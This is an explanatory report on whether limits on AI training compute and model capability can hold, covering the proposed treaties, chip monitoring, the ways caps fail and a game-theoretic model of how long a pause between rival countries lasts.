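# Whether limits on AI training compute and model capability hold under pressure, and how they fail

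## What a cap is and what it means for one to fail

A cap on AI development is a limit that developers may not exceed, or may exceed only with permission. Most caps that researchers have proposed limit the computation used to train a model. A capability cap instead stops a model's training or release once the model can do a specified dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, unless stated safeguards exist. Both are meant to keep AI systems from becoming more dangerous than their developers and governments can handle.

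Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed or adopted limits on AI training compute and model capability since 2023, and they disagree about how long any of these limits could last. A cap is hard to keep when crossing it would win a company a market or give a country a military lead, and when rivals may already be crossing it.

### Training compute

Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, as the model processes text, images or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled.

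A count of chips converts into FLOP by multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

AI computing power is usually measured against the Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI work. Its peak speed is 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and an "H100-equivalent" is any quantity of AI chips with the same computing power. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so each H100 realistically performs about 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

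These estimates depend on the assumed number format and chip utilization. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume 50 percent utilization and an 8-bit format, in which an H100 runs twice as fast. Sixteen H100s then reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. With the lower figures above, the same chips need 18 days and five years. These assumptions alone can make an estimate of how many chips could break a cap, and how soon, wrong by a factor of two or three.

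### Why compute stands in for capability

A regulator who fears what a model can do would rather limit its capabilities directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer to do this in their own draft treaty, but they note that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A developer can, however, estimate compute in advance, because it has to reserve the chips.

The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws. As training compute rises, along with data and parameters, a model's error on material it has not seen falls smoothly. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives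 no credit for partly correct answers, though that may be the right way to score a dangerous skill.

Compute is also easier to count and control than the other ingredients of AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that chips are physical, that their owners can deny them to others, whereas code and data can be copied freely, and that few companies hold enough of them for frontier training. This is partly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

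Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as the most suitable measure available, but call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Improvements made after the main training run, which engineers call pre-training, can add as much performance as five to twenty times more training compute would. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the correlation between training compute and capability has since weakened. Newer systems gain ability from computing for longer when they answer a question and from data that other models generate, and a count of pre-training operations misses much of that.

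### Caps and trigger thresholds

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then base any restrictions on tests of those models. Such a rule sets a trigger threshold, a level that imposes duties such as reporting or testing but forbids nothing.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider that does all this may still train a model with 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP, so the threshold is not a cap. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP also imposes duties without forbidding any training run, as did the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning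 to office.

A cap needs a more accurate proxy than a trigger threshold does. If a trigger threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests, but if a cap catches it, nobody gets the model. An outdated trigger threshold still gives the regulator a list of models to examine, whereas an outdated cap either forbids harmless work or allows the models it was meant to stop.

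### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap limits the total FLOP used in a training run. Another kind limits the computing speed, in FLOP/s, of a facility or a linked cluster of chips. Sixteen H100s could reach any total given enough years, so a speed limit works by making large training runs take too long.

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes limits on how a company divides its compute. At least 70 percent would go to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of AI restraint, assumes that capability research takes half of all compute at full speed. Because the cap is a percentage, the amount of compute it allows grows as the company's total grows. In that model compute doubles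 every six months, so a research budget cut from 50 percent to 5 would regain its old absolute size in about 20 months. Someone would also have to sort compute into categories, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists that classification among the things inspectors would have to check. Under a full pause, they would check only that no compute trains or improves models.

Capability caps apply to the model itself rather than the inputs used to build it. One variant from the AI Futures Project would let companies use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier or scored below a set level on a capability index. The group also describes a cap on estimated risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Most of these ideas aim at pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without stopping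 it.

One agreement can limit both compute and capability. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted caps compute and also lets its technical body pause a permitted training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities.

### The values that proposals name

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, mainly to see whether inspectors could enforce them. It found that four name specific compute levels. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, possibly for decades. Another is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future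 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre gives his numbers in the *Appendixes*.

| Proposal | Total FLOP: prohibited above | Total FLOP: licensed or monitored above | FLOP/s: prohibited above | FLOP/s: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for further training of older models) | 10^22 | none given | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16) |
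| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The "prohibited" columns hold bans. In the other two, Koopmanschap and Barten classify the Miotti and Aguirre levels as licensing and the Scher levels as monitoring, but the proposals don't fit these classes neatly. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10^22 FLOP, so that level is a cap with a permission clause. Aguirre's 10^25 level requires only an entry in a government database, so it is a trigger threshold. His 10^18 FLOP/s level is stricter, since a cluster that fast would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. His 10^20 FLOP/s level applies to running a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues call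 10^25 an "initial ceiling" and would apply "higher scrutiny" above it, which sounds softer than a ban, although their stated purpose is to halt training above some level.

The highest of the strict ceilings is a thousand times the lowest. At fivefold growth a year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives, training compute would take a little over four years to grow that much. The lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, was already below the frontier when Scher and colleagues proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of that year. They set the ceiling this low as a safety margin, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and because they expect better algorithms to make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more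 capable.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months. A cluster at Miotti's speed ceiling, roughly 10,000 H100s, would take about eight years, so under that proposal the speed limit would constrain developers long before the limit on total compute did.

### Pressure

Pressure is what an actor gains by exceeding a cap, or loses by keeping it while rivals do not. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that pauses alone could give up years of work and its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. A pause is also more expensive for a company that has committed to large compute bills. The paper cites an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that stretch years ahead. As for countries,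 Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

Compliance with a cap may not fall in proportion to pressure. If each actor keeps the cap mainly because the others do, there may be a tipping point at which a small increase in pressure leads most of them to break it.

### Four ways to fail

Imagine a treaty that caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP.

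A violation is a breach of a cap that is in force. For example, a member state might train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP at an undeclared site, which would take about three months on 10,000 H100s. Those chips are hidden capacity, meaning that the treaty's enforcers do not know about them. The run is also a breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the cap by one party. The other members have a response window, which is the time they have to act before the breakout becomes decisive. If they find the site only in the eleventh week, most of that window may have passed.

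A developer circumvents a cap by following its wording while still getting the result it was meant to prevent. Suppose the treaty counts only pre-training. A company could stop pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and improve the model in later stages, which don't count. If those stages are equivalent to multiplying compute by five to twenty, the range Heim and Koessler give, the finished model could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. How much a company can gain this way depends on which compute counts toward the cap, and experts disagree about that. EU law includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring it each time is impractical. Aguirre would add the compute of any larger model whose output was used to train a smaller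 one.

A cap can become obsolete without anyone trying to evade it. Researchers keep finding better training methods, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. Three years into the treaty, a company can use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. Heim and Koessler treat such gains as gradual technical progress, distinct from active circumvention. The two may be hard to separate in practice, since a compute cap gives every developer under it a reason to look for more efficient methods.

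Withdrawal happens when those who set the cap loosen, suspend or repeal it. For example, a company outside the treaty might announce a stronger model, and within a month the members might agree to raise the cap to 10^27.

A compute cap can fail even when everyone obeys it, because it limits only one of the things that determine capability. Roughly, what a training run achieves depends on its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If efficiency triples each year, a legal run of 10^25 FLOP achieves after one year what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods in use when the treaty began, and after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^25. Inspectors would record a violation as a breach, but their records would not show this kind of failure. Finding out whether the cap still limits capability therefore requires testing what models trained at the ceiling can do.

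Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests and revising the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given performance on less compute than before. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Requiring both approvals makes it harder to loosen the cap by vote, but it also lets either government block the reductions needed to keep the cap up to date.

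## The case that control of chips makes a cap enforceable

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialized chips, which in turn need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies can make the chips. Supporters of a compute cap argue that if governments know where nearly all of these chips are and what they are used for, anyone who breaks the cap will have to do it either slowly or where governments can see it.

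Four of the proposals compared earlier rest on this argument. Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the limit into the hardware, with chips that stop once a run reaches a set number of operations or that work only under a valid licence. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would license developers, require approval before large runs, and fit chips with kill switches. Scher and colleagues go furthest. Theirs is the only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared that makes owners gather their chips into monitored facilities, and it is written as a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary.

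### The draft agreement

The draft puts an executive council of the United States and China in charge. The council can admit other members later, and a technical body under it runs the monitoring. To get approval for a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit its training code, give supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in such a run would suggest that someone had done banned research. The technical body may grant exemptions from the 10^24 FLOP ceiling for safe uses such as medical technology.

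Developers have already published the weights (the files that hold a model's parameters) of many older models, so no government can stop people from running them. A government can still stop anyone from improving them with a large amount of new training, which is why the ceiling for further training of older models is lower.

The second part of the draft requires any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. States have 120 days to find these clusters and move them, though large data centers can stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of small clusters would hand them over to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s and partly because that many would take a long time to reach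 the 10^24 ceiling.

Owners may keep using their chips for inference, which means running a finished model. This concession depends on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. It would have to be reconsidered if a model could do AI research by itself. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to monitor even very small clusters. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, thinks this could be too difficult and that the practical course is never to train such a model.

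The draft would also ban some research to keep the compute ceiling from becoming obsolete, including work on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips or new ways to make them. This is the part most likely to offend researchers, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it themselves. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier models number in the hundreds, few enough to make monitoring them conceivable. They concede that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice. Barnett adds that interviewing human researchers would achieve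 far less once AI systems could do the research.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any such agreement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips from forbidden use, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

### Keeping monitored chips from forbidden use

Inside a declared facility, inspectors mainly have to tell training from inference. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, so connecting them with low-bandwidth cables allows inference but makes large-scale training impractical. The draft adds resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun a declared job and compare the results. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they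 stay off.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcing a cap to be feasible mainly because the chips can be switched off. When every chip sits in a known building, an operator can cut the power to all of them at a single point without any new technology. A lower cap is more expensive to enforce, since more actors can break it, but the method still works because inspectors monitor each chip individually.

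Switching chips off also ends any income from them. Barnett calls it a last resort for that reason, and a regime that often had to do it would give members a strong motive to leave. The case for a durable cap is therefore stronger if monitoring is reliable and cheap, but monitoring technology lags behind what the proposals require.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature. One example is a meter on the chip that counts operations. In one design, small security blocks spread across the chip deduct each authorized computation from an allowance. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but they were designed for debugging and the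 chip's firmware can reach them, so they are a poor defence against an owner who wants to cheat. Software that recognizes training from power and network data has reached 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate, but no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Ansari cites estimates that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues, drawing on the same study, use two to five years for development and hope that technicians could retrofit existing chips in one or two more, provided that governments were already tracking them. An agreement signed before the meters were in place would have to depend on people on site. Ansari also argues that AI chips could be built to reveal tampering, a more modest standard than hardware that nobody can break. The International Atomic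 Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, relies on seals and cameras that work this way. This standard is more realistic, but it helps only if someone acts when tampering is found.

Military and intelligence sites are a harder problem than the engineering. Some have more computing power than 16 H100s and use it for work unrelated to AI, and their owners will not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive facilities, which Scher and colleagues admit could look unfair to other members. An honest government would also still face the problem Barnett describes, because it would have to convince its rivals that the rooms they may not enter contain nothing forbidden.

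### Bringing new chips under monitoring

The second task is the most likely to succeed because so few companies make AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that keeps an AI processor supplied with data. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on these chips. An inspectorate could cover this industry by watching a modest number of factories.

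Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a declared facility. Any plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Chip sales between members would be presumed approved, and sales to outsiders presumed refused. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter, and even a transfer between members would need the consent of both the United States and China. This is meant to guard against a country joining, building up an industry and then leaving, since a factory can produce chips for many years while each chip is useful for only a few. The council could also limit total yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

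These rules give countries a reason to join, because only members may own large AI clusters or make AI chips, and members can keep earning money from both. Taiwan needs special handling because it is not a party to most treaties. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan has not joined but treats as binding, and under which it lets the IAEA inspect its facilities.

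If monitoring of chip production failed, governments could halt production, which is a credible fallback because there are so few plants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that control of new chips is feasible today. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. That could change if dangerous models needed only simpler chips. But even a simpler factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied, so the search for hidden data centers would fail before the search for hidden factories.

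Control of production also makes that search finite. If every new chip goes to a known site, inspectors only have to find chips made before the agreement began. Anyone hiding those chips cannot replace them as they wear out.

The advantage may not last. China already has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips, and Ansari warns that developing the monitoring hardware may take about as long as chip-making stays this concentrated. Supporters of the draft cite this as a reason to act early.

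### Finding hidden chips

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to control, and counting new ones does not help. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total, since a group needs only enough for one forbidden run.

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, to estimate how many chips could be missing. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million held by a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number is a very loose upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.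 A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch had located facilities holding only about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

The chance of finding a site depends on its size. In the table below, the times and deadlines come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the descriptions of the first four sizes largely follow Koopmanschap and Barten. All of them are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

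| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How it looks to a searcher | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | conspicuous, and often publicly reported | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | mostly detectable, with a 10 MW load and industrial cooling | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | fits in a 12-meter container | day 100 |
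| 16 | 2 years | satellites and power records are no help | year 2 |

The last deadline is hard to reconcile with the 120 days that the draft gives states to declare every covered cluster. The search for the smallest clusters is evidently expected to continue long after that legal deadline.

Satellite images can reveal large sites by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it, but the building can be as small as 2,000 square meters. Such large cooling equipment stands out on a small building, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. By contrast, a site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100 chips, the outdoor equipment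 looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly what 100 chips use. Millions of ordinary businesses draw about that much power too. Large data centers can also be hard to identify, because cryptocurrency mines and aluminum smelters draw similarly large, steady loads and a data center could be disguised as one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure none has become a data center.

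The 10,000-chip boundary is uncertain because it rests on a single piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images, and it found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at this scale, but not the smallest scale at which it works. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

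Deliberate concealment makes larger sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They consider concealment the least studied part of their analysis.

How much undetected chips matter depends on how high the cap is. A thousand chips, which searchers could easily miss, would exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 in 12 days. The same chips would take about 32 years to exceed the 10^27 cap that Miotti and Aguirre propose. A higher cap is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also permits more capable models.

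Scher and colleagues accept a cap that is harder to police because it provides a safety margin, and that margin also gives inspectors time. They do not expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous with the methods of 2025, so a cheat would have to go well past the cap to gain much. Suppose a decisive advantage takes 10^27 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 hidden chips would need a little over three years to get there, and 100,000 would need about four months. The more cautious assumptions used earlier would more than double both times. Inspectors could therefore miss a small site for quite a while without letting a cheat gain a decisive advantage, but not a site near the largest size that can still be concealed.

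Sales records from chip makers and server companies can supplement satellite searches. They cover secret government programs as well, since these probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, but they don't cover smuggled chips. A large project also involves many people, from AI researchers to the technicians who install the cooling, and some of them may be afraid of what they are helping to build. The draft would void their non-disclosure agreements and offer asylum to them and their families. This method, too, gets weaker as sites get smaller, because fewer employees means fewer potential witnesses.

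According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only two of the four proposals, the draft and *A Narrow Path*, include measures to find hidden sites. The other two, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, focus on controlling the chips that the authorities already know about.

When evidence points to a particular building, the draft allows a challenge inspection. The host country has to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch it and search vehicles that leave. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year, which is plenty for confirming good leads but far too few for searching thousands of ordinary buildings.

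A more serious weakness of the procedure is that an inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, which at first consists of only the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, and they are the two countries most able to build a secret cluster. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence services, whose independent work the draft supports.

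### Training spread over many small sites

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a large training run needs a large building. Distributed training, in which many separate clusters train one model over ordinary network links, would weaken that assumption. Each cluster could be small enough to escape monitoring even if their combined compute exceeded the cap. Barnett calls this one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model outside the monitored facilities.

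If training could be spread across clusters without losing efficiency, about 24 clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, with chips worth some $12 million at 2025 prices. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year would take 2,000 such clusters and about $1 billion of chips. Slow links between clusters reduce efficiency, so the real numbers would be higher. A well-funded company could afford the smaller project. The larger one would probably need a state's backing and would have to keep thousands of sites secret, which would give intelligence agencies far more chances to detect it.

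The draft already contains some defences. It treats scattered chips as one cluster if they are networked to run workloads together, forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to avoid the rules, and bans research into distributed methods. It counts memory as well as speed, so a set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the amount in 16 H100s, is subject to monitoring even if the chips are slow. A model has to fit in memory while it trains, so a memory limit restricts what a small site can contribute. Barnett thinks a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be enough.

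If it is not, governments could lower the permitted size. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step. Halving the limit would bring a modest gain by forcing a cheater to use twice as many sites. But monitoring would extend to anyone with about $250,000 worth of AI chips, and inspectors would have to look for clusters that are even harder to find. Each further cut would affect more owners with no interest in frontier AI, and eventually people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer machines and say it would be wrong to try.

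Internet providers could also look for the data transfers that link the sites, but this would mean monitoring a lot of innocent traffic, and Barnett expects that competent adversaries might evade it. Distributed training therefore doesn't immediately defeat a cap, but the countermeasures make the cap more intrusive and so harder to defend politically. If the research ban kept distributed methods from improving, governments would need the other measures much less, so the ban is more important to the scheme than its place in the draft suggests.

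### Political will and the response to a breach

All of this applies only once the major powers have agreed to the regime. Scher and colleagues say the political will for that does not exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that it does. The draft suggests working up to an agreement in stages, starting with exchanges of information about data centers, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits.

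They expect governments to go along once leaders understand the danger. David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat. This comparison works if governments see superintelligence as a threat to whoever builds it. MIRI, where the draft's co-authors work, opens its *Summary* (2026) with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from a secret project. But one that expected to control the result would see a chance of lasting military superiority and face enormous pressure to cheat. The strength of the whole case depends on which of these beliefs prevails, and chip monitoring cannot determine that.

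Even a government that wanted to keep the agreement might stop trusting the others to keep it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may at some point weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse. Refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement are reversible, but better training methods and dangerous models that have already been trained are almost impossible to take back. On this view, the current lack of political will is not decisive, and it makes sense to track chips now so that leaders can still restrain AI if they change their minds.

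Detection also has to lead to consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors find a violation, leaving open what should follow and whether it would deter anyone. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The draft, however, gives a country accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If these fail, or in an emergency, any member may take "protective actions," which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. Other members promise not to retaliate. Before withdrawing, a country must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

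In principle this is fast enough, because the exchange of questions and answers takes about a week, while a hidden site would need months or years to get far past the ceiling. It is less certain that anyone would carry out the threat. The draft cites strikes on Iraq and Iran as precedents for force, but both countries were much weaker than their attackers. It also cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear program despite sanctions. The most capable violator of an AI treaty would be the United States or China, and neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking a major war.

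Scher and colleagues list some alternatives that would not require an attack. Each country could install permanent shutdown switches in the other's clusters, new chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or members could place their most important data centers in third countries. Any of these would make the response more credible, because it would already be in place when a breach occurred. The draft adopts none of them and instead uses "minimal deterrence methods".

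## The case that caps buy a limited amount of time

A cap that will fail within a few years may still be worth having if governments and companies use those years well. People who take this view do not expect chip controls to hold indefinitely, so they ask how long a cap can last, what makes it fail sooner, and whether the world is better prepared when it ends.

How much time a cap gains depends first on who agrees to it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year by halting its AI industry on its own, because China would take roughly that long to catch up. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

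A year of delay may achieve little by itself. The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), simulated a leading country that pauses for 12 months while its rival keeps going. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if neither country pauses. It is still 71 percent if the leader's companies spend the pause serving customers and do no dedicated safety research, but it falls to 29 percent if they move their research compute into safety work. These percentages come from assumptions, including that safety research makes every later model less dangerous and that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other. Without that last assumption, the pause with safety research only reduces the risk from 99 percent to 94 percent.

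### How the response window shrinks

Gan mainly studies a pause that two countries keep together. It begins when AI can do the engineering work of building AI, a milestone called the Automated Coder. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up methods from the leader.

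Suppose that only the leader stops. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. With δ at about 13 percent and u at 3.9, the follower gets four fifths of its progress from the leader and needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. In the full model research speeds up over time, and Gan chose the inputs to give the same 12 months.

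Now suppose both countries stop but keep installing chips. The gap in capability stays the same, while compute doubles every six months. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that secretly breaks the agreement after two years does its own research four times as fast as one that breaks it on the first day. Diffusion is no faster than before, so the catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74 months.

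To stay ahead, the leader must discover the follower's secret program and restart its own before the follower catches up. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

### What deterrence costs

A shorter window makes an agreement more expensive to police. Gan gives each outcome a value that combines the chance of survival, a country's share of control afterwards, and the cost of development. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. Inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts and the result is a race. A country therefore has no reason to cheat as long as

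3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

where w is the response window in months and e^(−mw) is the chance that cheating goes unnoticed for that long. Solving for m gives a minimum of 0.383 / w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that makes more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

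| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Value of cooperation after paying for it (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

In month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

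The agreement could also fail before month 18.9. Gan shows only that cooperation is one possible outcome, and if each country expects the other to race, both will. Monitoring deters a secret program by making it a bad bet on average, but a given program could still escape detection. The minimum monitoring required at the start has a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret program within 12 months. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a program has about an even chance of going unnoticed for a year. A government that valued a breakout more highly than Gan assumes might well try one, and it could easily succeed.

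### Which assumptions set the date

Gan presents the example as a scenario and calls its last date a conditional boundary, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The AI Futures Project used its own judgement to estimate the lead of four to eight months and the year of catch-up time. The values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on these inputs.

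| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
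| The follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

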